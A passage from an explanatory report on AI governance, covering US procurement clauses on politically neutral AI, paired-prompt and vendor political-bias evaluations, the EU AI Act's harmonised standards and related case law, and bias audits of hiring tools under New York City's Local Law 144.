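The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers, contains a ready-made clause that depends much less on intent. It defines neutrality by the system's default behaviour, which must not systematically favour or disfavour any political party, ideology or viewpoint. The word "intentionally" remains only in a narrower duty not to embed partisan framing in answers to general questions.

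Under this clause, the agency with the lopsided carbon-tax essays only has to show that the pattern is systematic and material. The contractor must then fix it at no extra cost, whatever caused it. Contractors must also test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. The clause sets no pass mark, and it describes the question sets as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined, so it is unclear who writes them.

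If a contractor fails to correct the problem in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level. But the letter exempts management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the national laboratories, because the department found research too complicated for the policy. The department promised separate guidance.

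Read literally, the ban on disfavouring any "viewpoint" conflicts with truth-seeking. If a user asks whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, the truthful answer is yes, which disfavours the opposing view. The department presumably does not want a chatbot to give both views equal weight on questions of fact, but its clause has no rule for such cases, and reviewers may disagree about which questions are factual.

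### The General Services Administration's clause

The clause with the widest reach comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft of 6 March, would require contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the two principles, and it again named DEI. The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it would not have to disclose, and could suspend the system until the contractor dealt with any problems. If the government ended a contract for a breach of the principles, the contractor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs.

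GSA's revised draft, published on 17 June, dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have had to ensure compliance rather than just try to comply. *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable, quotes a longer ban on intentionally introducing partisan judgments, which now mentioned the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and system prompts. Every developer selects training data, usually for reasons unrelated to politics.

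The June draft was milder in other respects. It no longer mentioned DEI. It also limited a contractor's liability for decommissioning and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA had received more than 75 comments when the consultation closed on 3 August. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would be irrational to hold a platform responsible for other companies' models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A coalition of contractors wrote that firms cannot guarantee the neutrality of models made by other companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other advocacy groups supported the draft's privacy rules but wanted the principles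 removed. They argued that nobody had explained how to measure "objectivity", and that this omission would let an administration press developers to change their models for political ends.

GSA conceded most of this in the final clause, which it issued at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The final clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

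| Text | Duty concerning neutrality | Names DEI? | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, no intentional encoding of judgments | Yes | End the contract after time to fix the problem, and charge decommissioning costs |
| Budget office memorandum, December 2025 | The same | No | End the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
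| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Yes | Test, suspend, end the contract, charge costs |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favouring by default | No | Withhold payment, suspend functions, end the contract |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure that the principles are followed | No | Test, suspend, end the contract after notice, charge limited costs |
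| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | No | Test, suspend at any time, charge costs up to 25 per cent of the order |

The final clause still gives the government the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", but doesn't define the phrase. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the groups that wrote with EPIC, pointed out that it could mean very different things to different people. Marta might see such content in the chatbot's advice that leaving a marriage can be a responsible choice, while Tomas might see it in the advice to wait six months.

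Contractors must also still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA deleted its list of them. The principles are listed in the executive order, which GSA cannot change. Under the order, agencies must still require compliance with both principles in every contract for a language model, so an agency that relies on the GSA clause alone may not fully comply with the order.

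### No known termination

There appears to be no public record of an agency ending a contract because a model was untruthful or ideologically slanted. The government's best-known break with an AI company, Anthropic, came shortly before the March draft, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. That dispute was about Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, not their answers to political questions.

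The absence of terminations is weak evidence that the models comply. Agencies had until March 2026 to prepare their policies, vendors get time to fix problems, and an agency that dislikes a model can let the contract expire. Developers may also have changed their models in advance, which contract files would not show.

### How a paired-prompt test works

Vought and the Energy Department both mention paired prompts as a way to test for bias. A tester writes two requests that differ only in political direction, such as one for a short essay arguing that voters should have to show photo identification and one for a short essay arguing that they should not. The model answers each in a separate conversation, so it can't balance one answer against the other.

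A person or a judge model then compares the two essays. If the first has four developed arguments with evidence, and the second has two arguments and a closing paragraph about election fraud, the tested model has treated the requests unequally. Neither essay would look biased by itself, since both do what the user asked. The grader also doesn't have to decide who is right about voter identification to make this comparison.

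The method depends on finding requests that are mirror images. A request for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism does not mirror a request for one arguing that they don't, because the evidence overwhelmingly shows that they don't. A truthful model should treat the two requests differently, and a tester who includes the pair will penalise it for doing so.

A tester who counts only the evenly handled pairs can also miss a consistent slant. Suppose two models each handle 90 of 100 pairs evenly, so both score 90 per cent. The first is a little erratic, favouring the left in five of the other ten pairs and the right in five, while the second has a consistent slant because it favours the left in all ten.

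### What the companies measured

Two large developers published political evaluations of their own models in autumn 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used the paired method, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, analysis and humour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for even-handedness and checked whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

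Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored only 66. The judge was grading itself and its competitors. Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, whose grades matched the original judge's on 92 per cent of the sampled cases, while human graders agreed with each other on 85 per cent. That makes simple favouritism less likely, though two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

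Scores for acknowledging opposing views were much lower. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46 per cent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28 per cent, although the two scored nearly the same on even-handedness, the main measure. An agency that cared most about balance within each answer would see a large difference between them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) tested the company's own models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political language, presenting opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user had not asked for that, and refusing without good reason.

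OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but were less objective on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal wording reduced their objectivity more than strongly conservative wording did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias.

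This figure is compatible with Anthropic's 89 per cent for GPT-5 because the two cover different kinds of request. Most people ask ChatGPT about recipes, homework or code, so an estimate based on all its traffic would be low even if the model handled politics badly. Anthropic tested only political requests. A vendor could truthfully put either number in its documents, and the memorandum does not specify which one the agency should prefer.

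Both companies have since replaced the models they tested, so the scores are of little use to an agency buying today, but the methods are more useful. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so an agency could run the same test on current models and compare vendors on equal terms.

### Slant as users see it

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The participants made about 180,000 comparisons. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant, but Republicans perceived it as stronger. Participants rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. They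 saw less slant in the answers when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

This finding supports the administration's complaint that models lean left, and it is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion because readers across parties agreed. It is weaker evidence that developers made the models slanted deliberately. The study measured how readers perceived the answers, and any of the possible explanations for the carbon-tax essays could also apply here. Readers may also see a slant in a plain statement of fact if one party dislikes the fact.

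These tests and rules define neutrality differently, so the same model can pass one and fail another. For example, a chatbot that flatters everyone might tell an angry conservative that liberals are ruining the country, and tell an angry liberal with equal energy that conservatives are. It could do very well on a paired test of even-handedness because it treats both sides alike. It would score lower on OpenAI's test for amplifying the user's language. The Energy Department might find no breach because the chatbot favours no party overall, or it might object that each answer promotes one. Under the executive order, the vendor could argue that the users had prompted the judgments.

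## European Union: fundamental rights in technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to keep the risks that certain AI systems pose to fundamental rights at an acceptable level, but it does not define "acceptable". Two private standards organisations are writing technical standards to supply the details, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows an officially recognised standard. For most of these systems, no outsider checks the company's work before the product goes on sale.

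### What a provider has to do

The EU's fundamental rights are those in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as dignity, privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. They have an advantage over Russia's seventeen values and China's twelve because courts have applied them to disputes for decades and published their reasons. For example, a lawyer can look up what judges decided about a pension scheme that excluded part-time workers, most of whom were women. But rights can conflict, and most have limits, so the case law does not provide a checklist.

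The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit, and assessing welfare or asylum claims, or AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The chatbot that advises unhappy wives probably belongs to neither group. The Act mostly classifies systems by their use, whereas the Russian and Chinese tests assess a model's answers.

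Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under Article 9, the company (the "provider") must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must test the software against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and repeat the process for as long as the product is in use. The Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who decides this; in practice, the provider is the first to do so.

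*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that these methods come from product safety. The Act defines risk as engineers usually do, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That works well for a lift, because engineers can estimate how often a cable will break and how badly people will be hurt. It is harder to apply when the software moves a woman from third place to thirtieth, because she may never find out and there is no agreed scale for how severe this is.

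Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. To find out whether the software disadvantages Roma applicants, however, the company needs to know which applicants are Roma, and data protection law generally forbids it from recording that. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps an exception for this purpose and extends it to employers and others who use the systems. They may process such data only if it is strictly necessary and if artificial or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must delete it afterwards.

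### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A provider can work out its own way of meeting these duties and defend it to the authorities, or it can follow a harmonised standard, which is easier. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested in support of EU law. Under Article 40, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

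The process starts with a request from the Commission. It made its first request for AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025, according to drafting committee slides held by the Council of the EU. The requests go to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They gave the work to a joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, and the Danish standards body provides its secretariat.

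Working groups in JTC 21 write a draft. The draft then goes to "enquiry", when national standards bodies collect comments from companies, campaigners and anyone else in their own countries, and vote on the text. If the draft gets enough support, CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, sometimes after a second vote.

The Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the legal provisions, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption begins only with that publication, so a standard that CEN and CENELEC have adopted has no special legal effect until then.

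Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that devises its own method does not get the presumption of conformity. It has to persuade a regulator that its method is good enough, and will probably pay lawyers to help. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

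### Which systems an outsider checks

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a "conformity assessment". For some products this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself by reviewing its own quality management and technical documents. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

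| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, welfare, policing, asylum and other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where it has not | A notified body |
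| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A company that makes biometric software, such as face recognition, doesn't need an outside examiner if it follows the standard. The July amendment applies a similar rule to products. Some product laws let manufacturers that follow standards assess themselves. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. Gaps in the standards matter more because the standards partly replace outside inspection.

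In an even earlier self-assessment, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, although it is on the Annex III list. The high-risk requirements then do not apply. The provider must write down its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system.

### Late standards and later dates

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025. That October, they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Among other things, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 was to finish the six most delayed drafts. Small groups write faster, but outsiders have a harder time influencing them.

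EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

EN 18286 probably changes less for job applicants than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it states that "This standard changes everything". The standard is for quality management systems, which cover how a company organises itself, including its policies, records and responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to enquiry, contains no method for managing risks to rights. It covers that part of the Act only if the provider also has a risk-management system that complies with Article 9, and the standard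 for such systems is still a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted; reference in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, including risks to rights | Draft; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft, in an edition dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; at enquiry from May 2026 |

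The European Union postponed the rules, citing delays to the standards and to national authorities. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the July amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028. A provider that has put a model of its system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design.

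A committee's delay helped postpone the law's duties by 16 months for systems that rank job applicants or assess asylum claims. The Commission took about three months to list EN 18286 in the Official Journal. If the risk-management standard appears in March 2027 and the Commission lists it as quickly, providers will have only about five months to apply it before the duties begin.

### What the risk-management draft requires

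CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, is the most important of these texts for rights. It adapts the usual product-safety method. The provider writes a policy on which risks it will accept, identifies hazards, estimates the risks, compares them with its own criteria, reduces those that are too high and evaluates the risk that remains. After the product goes on sale, the provider collects information and repeats the process.

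The draft defines harm to include any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person loses nothing by it or never notices. It separates absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. Severity does not have to be expressed as a number. These definitions would stop a provider from dismissing discrimination on the grounds that no applicant had complained.

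The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to its scope section, "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

To see what that means, suppose the CV software shortlists 20 per cent of the men who apply and 15 per cent of the women, partly because it marks down people with gaps in their careers. One provider might have decided in advance to accept a gap of this size. A second might have set a stricter limit, so that it has to change the software. A third might ignore the overall rates and check only whether men and women with the same qualifications get the same score. All three criteria are objective, in the sense that a colleague could apply them and get the same result. Each provider could complete every step of the process, and the women would get three different outcomes. (The next section covers New York City's attempt to make companies publish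 such figures.)

The draft defines an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Marta and Tomas could each write an honest company policy using that definition. A provider that searches the 71-page draft for the meaning of one value may be referred to society's values in general.

Leaving out a number makes sense because, if the standard fixed a permitted gap, some employers would follow it and still break the law. EU law treats a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage as indirect discrimination, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Judges therefore ask why the gap exists and whether the employer had a fairer alternative, so the same five-point gap might be lawful for one job and unlawful for another.

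The draft therefore prescribes a process but hardly any outcomes. It leaves the provider to make three of the five decisions between a value and a verdict, which are choosing the evidence, running the test and setting the pass mark. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with rights, but it is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and isn't binding. This guidance is hard to apply to absolute rights, because the method ends with an acceptable amount of remaining risk and absolute rights allow no interference.

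The bias standard may leave a similar choice to companies. According to the abstract in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, the standard's scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) under their own specification. If a provider never specified that career gaps shouldn't count against people, it could argue that the resulting bias was not unwanted. That argument might well fail, because the scope also allows for other kinds of bias and Article 10 would still apply, but it would be better if nobody could make it.

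Applicants might point out the problem with career gaps if someone asked them. An annex to the 2025 draft on quality management recommends that providers identify the groups their system could harm, consult them before design begins, and involve them in defining acceptable risk. This advice is sensible but not binding. The annex is informative and uses "should", whereas binding clauses in a standard use "shall", so a provider that consulted nobody would not breach any requirement in the annex.

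### The case against the committee

The best-known criticism predates the Act. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. They objected that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, that the European Parliament cannot veto a harmonised standard, and that consumer groups and other campaigners struggle to take part. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, by the digital rights network EDRi, quotes the consumer organisation ANEC, which called the arrangement "regulation by private bodies". EDRi wants any decision that needs democratic scrutiny kept out of standards.

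The available membership figures support part of this complaint. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies. This share is unsurprising because the work takes years and companies can pay their staff to do it. The national standards bodies vote on the final text, so company representatives do not necessarily hold a majority of votes, but the people who write the drafts decide what is put to the vote.

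The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) contributed to the risk-management draft. It also proposed more guidance on reducing bias when a working draft of the bias standard circulated in March 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness that reviews ETUC's regular newsletter for outsiders, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter helps people follow the work, but a union official with five weeks to comment on one draft is still at a disadvantage compared with a company that has someone in every working group. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is.

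*Standardised bias?* sorts the limits of standards on bias into feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. Even a committee with perfectly balanced membership could lack the expertise to turn indirect discrimination into a test. Much of the relevant knowledge is held by judges and specialist bodies. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights published its own report, *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, in 2025. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law, has chapters on missing data and on matching measures of fairness to their legal foundations. Engineers are unlikely to have already solved these problems if equality bodies still need a guide to them.

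### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the system can answer that the committee leaves others to decide what is acceptable, so it doesn't balance rights itself. It only describes how to look for risks, keep records and test a product, which engineers are good at. The risk-management draft mostly fits this description.

This reply is a strong answer to the charge that a committee is secretly making policy. It is less useful to the job applicant, because somebody still has to decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. If the legislature, the committee and the Commission all decline to decide, the company that sells the software will. Companies have even less of a mandate than JTC 21, and fewer people see their reasoning.

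The Commission can also refuse to publish a standard's reference or publish it with restrictions, and member states and the Parliament can formally object to a standard. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if, among other reasons, standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns. Few other laws on technical products give rights as a reason for overriding a standard. However, the threat to write common specifications is weaker than it looks, because drafting them takes time and staff, which is why the Commission asked for outside help. When the standards were late, the EU moved the deadline.

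A presumption of compliance can be disproved. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products, can investigate a system even if its provider followed every standard. Under Article 82, it can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights. An employer that uses the CV software must also obey discrimination law, regardless of the provider's certificate. A rejected applicant can sue, and the court will apply the test set by discrimination law.

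Under the July amendment, equality bodies and data protection authorities must request a provider's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which must answer without undue delay. They keep their existing powers, including, according to the amendment's preamble, any power to ask companies directly.

These safeguards mostly work after harm has occurred. A woman who never learns that hiring software ranked her thirtieth will not sue, and a regulator with thousands of products to monitor may never investigate. The critics' case is therefore strongest where providers assess their own compliance with an open-ended standard, as they do in hiring. The standard is only one of several checks on a face-recognition system that a notified body examines, or on a medical device with its own safety regime.

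### Meroni, James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org

EU courts have not yet ruled on the AI standards, but three earlier cases limit what the Commission can delegate to standards bodies and determine the legal status of the resulting standards.

*Meroni* (1958) is a case from the coal and steel community that preceded the EU. The community's executive, the High Authority, ran a fund, financed by steelmakers, that subsidized imported scrap metal. It left much of the fund's administration to two private bodies in Brussels. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review against objective criteria. It reasoned that delegating wide discretion would let a body the treaty had not created make policy, and would upset the balance between the institutions.

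If JTC 21 decided how much discrimination is acceptable, it would closely resemble the kind of body that *Meroni* forbids. "The current values of society" is hardly an objective criterion for reviewing its work. The usual defence is that nothing has been delegated, since standards are voluntary and the Commission decides their legal effect. The committee also makes a *Meroni* challenge harder by leaving the acceptable level open. *Meroni* concerns powers that a public institution hands over, so it is hard to apply to a law that requires companies to judge their own products.

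The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *James Elliott* (2016) weakened the argument that standards are merely voluntary. A Dublin builder had sued its supplier because crushed stone laid under a youth centre contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors and walls. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it had jurisdiction to interpret the standard because harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though a private body had written this one. It pointed out that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting of harmonised standards, and that their legal effects depend on publication in the Official Journal.

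The same judgment helps people harmed by a bad product. The presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale. By analogy, a provider that followed the risk-management standard couldn't expect its compliance to decide a discrimination claim.

The two cases are in some tension. In *James Elliott*, the Court treated standards as law because the Commission controls them, and that control is also the best answer to *Meroni*. The answer would be much weaker if the Commission only glanced at a standard before publishing it. The Commission can fairly easily check whether a text on logging matches the Act, but checking whether a process protects non-discrimination well enough requires the expertise that critics say the committee lacks. Litigants may therefore challenge the Commission's own review next.

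The third case concerned whether people may read harmonised standards without paying. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four of them, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their texts. In 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards are part of EU law, and people need to be able to check what the law requires of a product and whether the product complies. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

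This reasoning should cover EN 18286 now that its reference is in the Official Journal, but it does not obviously cover drafts. The German version of the risk-management draft was open for comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and DIN (2026) sold it from €173.40. Some standards bodies let people read drafts online for free during an enquiry, but the right that the Court recognised applies only after the text is final, when it is too late to comment.

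## New York City: bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 reduces fairness in hiring to a figure that a private auditor calculates and the employer publishes. The law prescribes a one-line formula for this figure, whereas the draft European standards let companies choose their own measure of discrimination. Few employers have published a result, though, and the city did little to enforce the law in its first two years.

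The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and it took effect on 5 July 2023. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their websites and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

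### Which employers and tools the law covers

The law applies to jobs located in the city, and to fully remote jobs if the employer has no office elsewhere, according to DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). It binds employers and employment agencies but not the vendors that build most of the tools. These vendors often operate outside the city's jurisdiction.

The statute covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed that phrase to three situations:

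- the employer relies on nothing but the tool's score, ranking or other simple output
- the employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached in another way, such as a recruiter's choice

Suppose two employers use the same CV-ranking software. The first gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and two interviewers 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit because the software outweighs each interviewer. The second gives the software and a single interviewer 50 per cent each. It doesn't need an audit because the two are weighted equally, even though the software has more influence there than at the first company. An applicant can't see these weights and has no formal way to challenge the employer's decision about them.

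Companies had lobbied for a narrow definition. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule. Vendors and hiring platforms generally found the law too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups often wanted DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. DCWP kept the test. This spares an employer who gives a score little weight from paying for an audit, but whether the law applies then depends on facts that only the employer knows.

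### The impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 200 women apply and the tool selects 60, their selection rate is 0.30. If it selects 90 of 200 men, their rate is 0.45. The women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67, and the men's is 1.00. (The invented CV software in the previous section, which shortlisted 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, would have a ratio of 0.75 for women.)

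Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. For a tool that scores people without selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top tenth, since two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top tenth.

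In DCWP's own sample audit, of a tool that rates "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Ratios for small groups are unstable. Two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women in the sample scored above the median, for a ratio of 0.67, and one more would have raised it to 1.00. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids reporting chance results but often means no result for indigenous applicants.

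The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. The employer may still be breaking discrimination law, but DCWP refers such claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The council relied on publicity, hoping that applicants would avoid biased tools and employers would buy fairer ones.

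The ratio also leaves out a good deal that matters to applicants:

- **Other kinds of discrimination.** Auditors do not have to examine disability, age, religion or pregnancy. In 2023 a company settled the first federal case on algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to race and sex could miss that entirely.
- **Job performance.** The calculation doesn't cover whether the people whom the tool selects do the job well. Software that picked names at random would score close to 1.00 with a large enough pool.
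- **The alternative.** Employers do not have to publish the same figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether a person would treat her better.

### Auditors and their data

Under the rule, an independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgment. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit can't work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The rule doesn't require a licence or professional qualification. Employers can choose and pay their own auditor, as companies do for financial audits.

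Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023, who disagreed about what independence means. Some auditors advised clients on reducing bias, while others thought that anyone who gave such advice could no longer audit the result. Two interviewees pointed out that American law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit, which the rule on employment relationships seems clearly to exclude.

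Auditors also struggled to get data, because vendors often hold it and the law does not require them to share it. One auditor said there was so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could "pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

The published audits confirm many of these worries. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits that employers and vendors had posted by early November 2024. In 54 per cent of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the rule requires. Some auditors had evidently divided by a different group's rate. One audit used random numbers as the scores of made-up applicants, so its ratios did not measure anything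 about the tool.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose the earlier example had another 50 applicants who had not stated their sex, and all were women. The women's ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.53 if the tool rejected them all, or rise to 0.98 if it selected them all. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

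### What 391 employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as job seekers would, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

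The students may have missed some documents. They didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email. But an applicant is unlikely to search harder than a trained student with half an hour to look. Most of the employers they checked hire Cornell graduates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

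Employers' published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios. Withholding poor results could be rational, because a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant win a much more expensive lawsuit.

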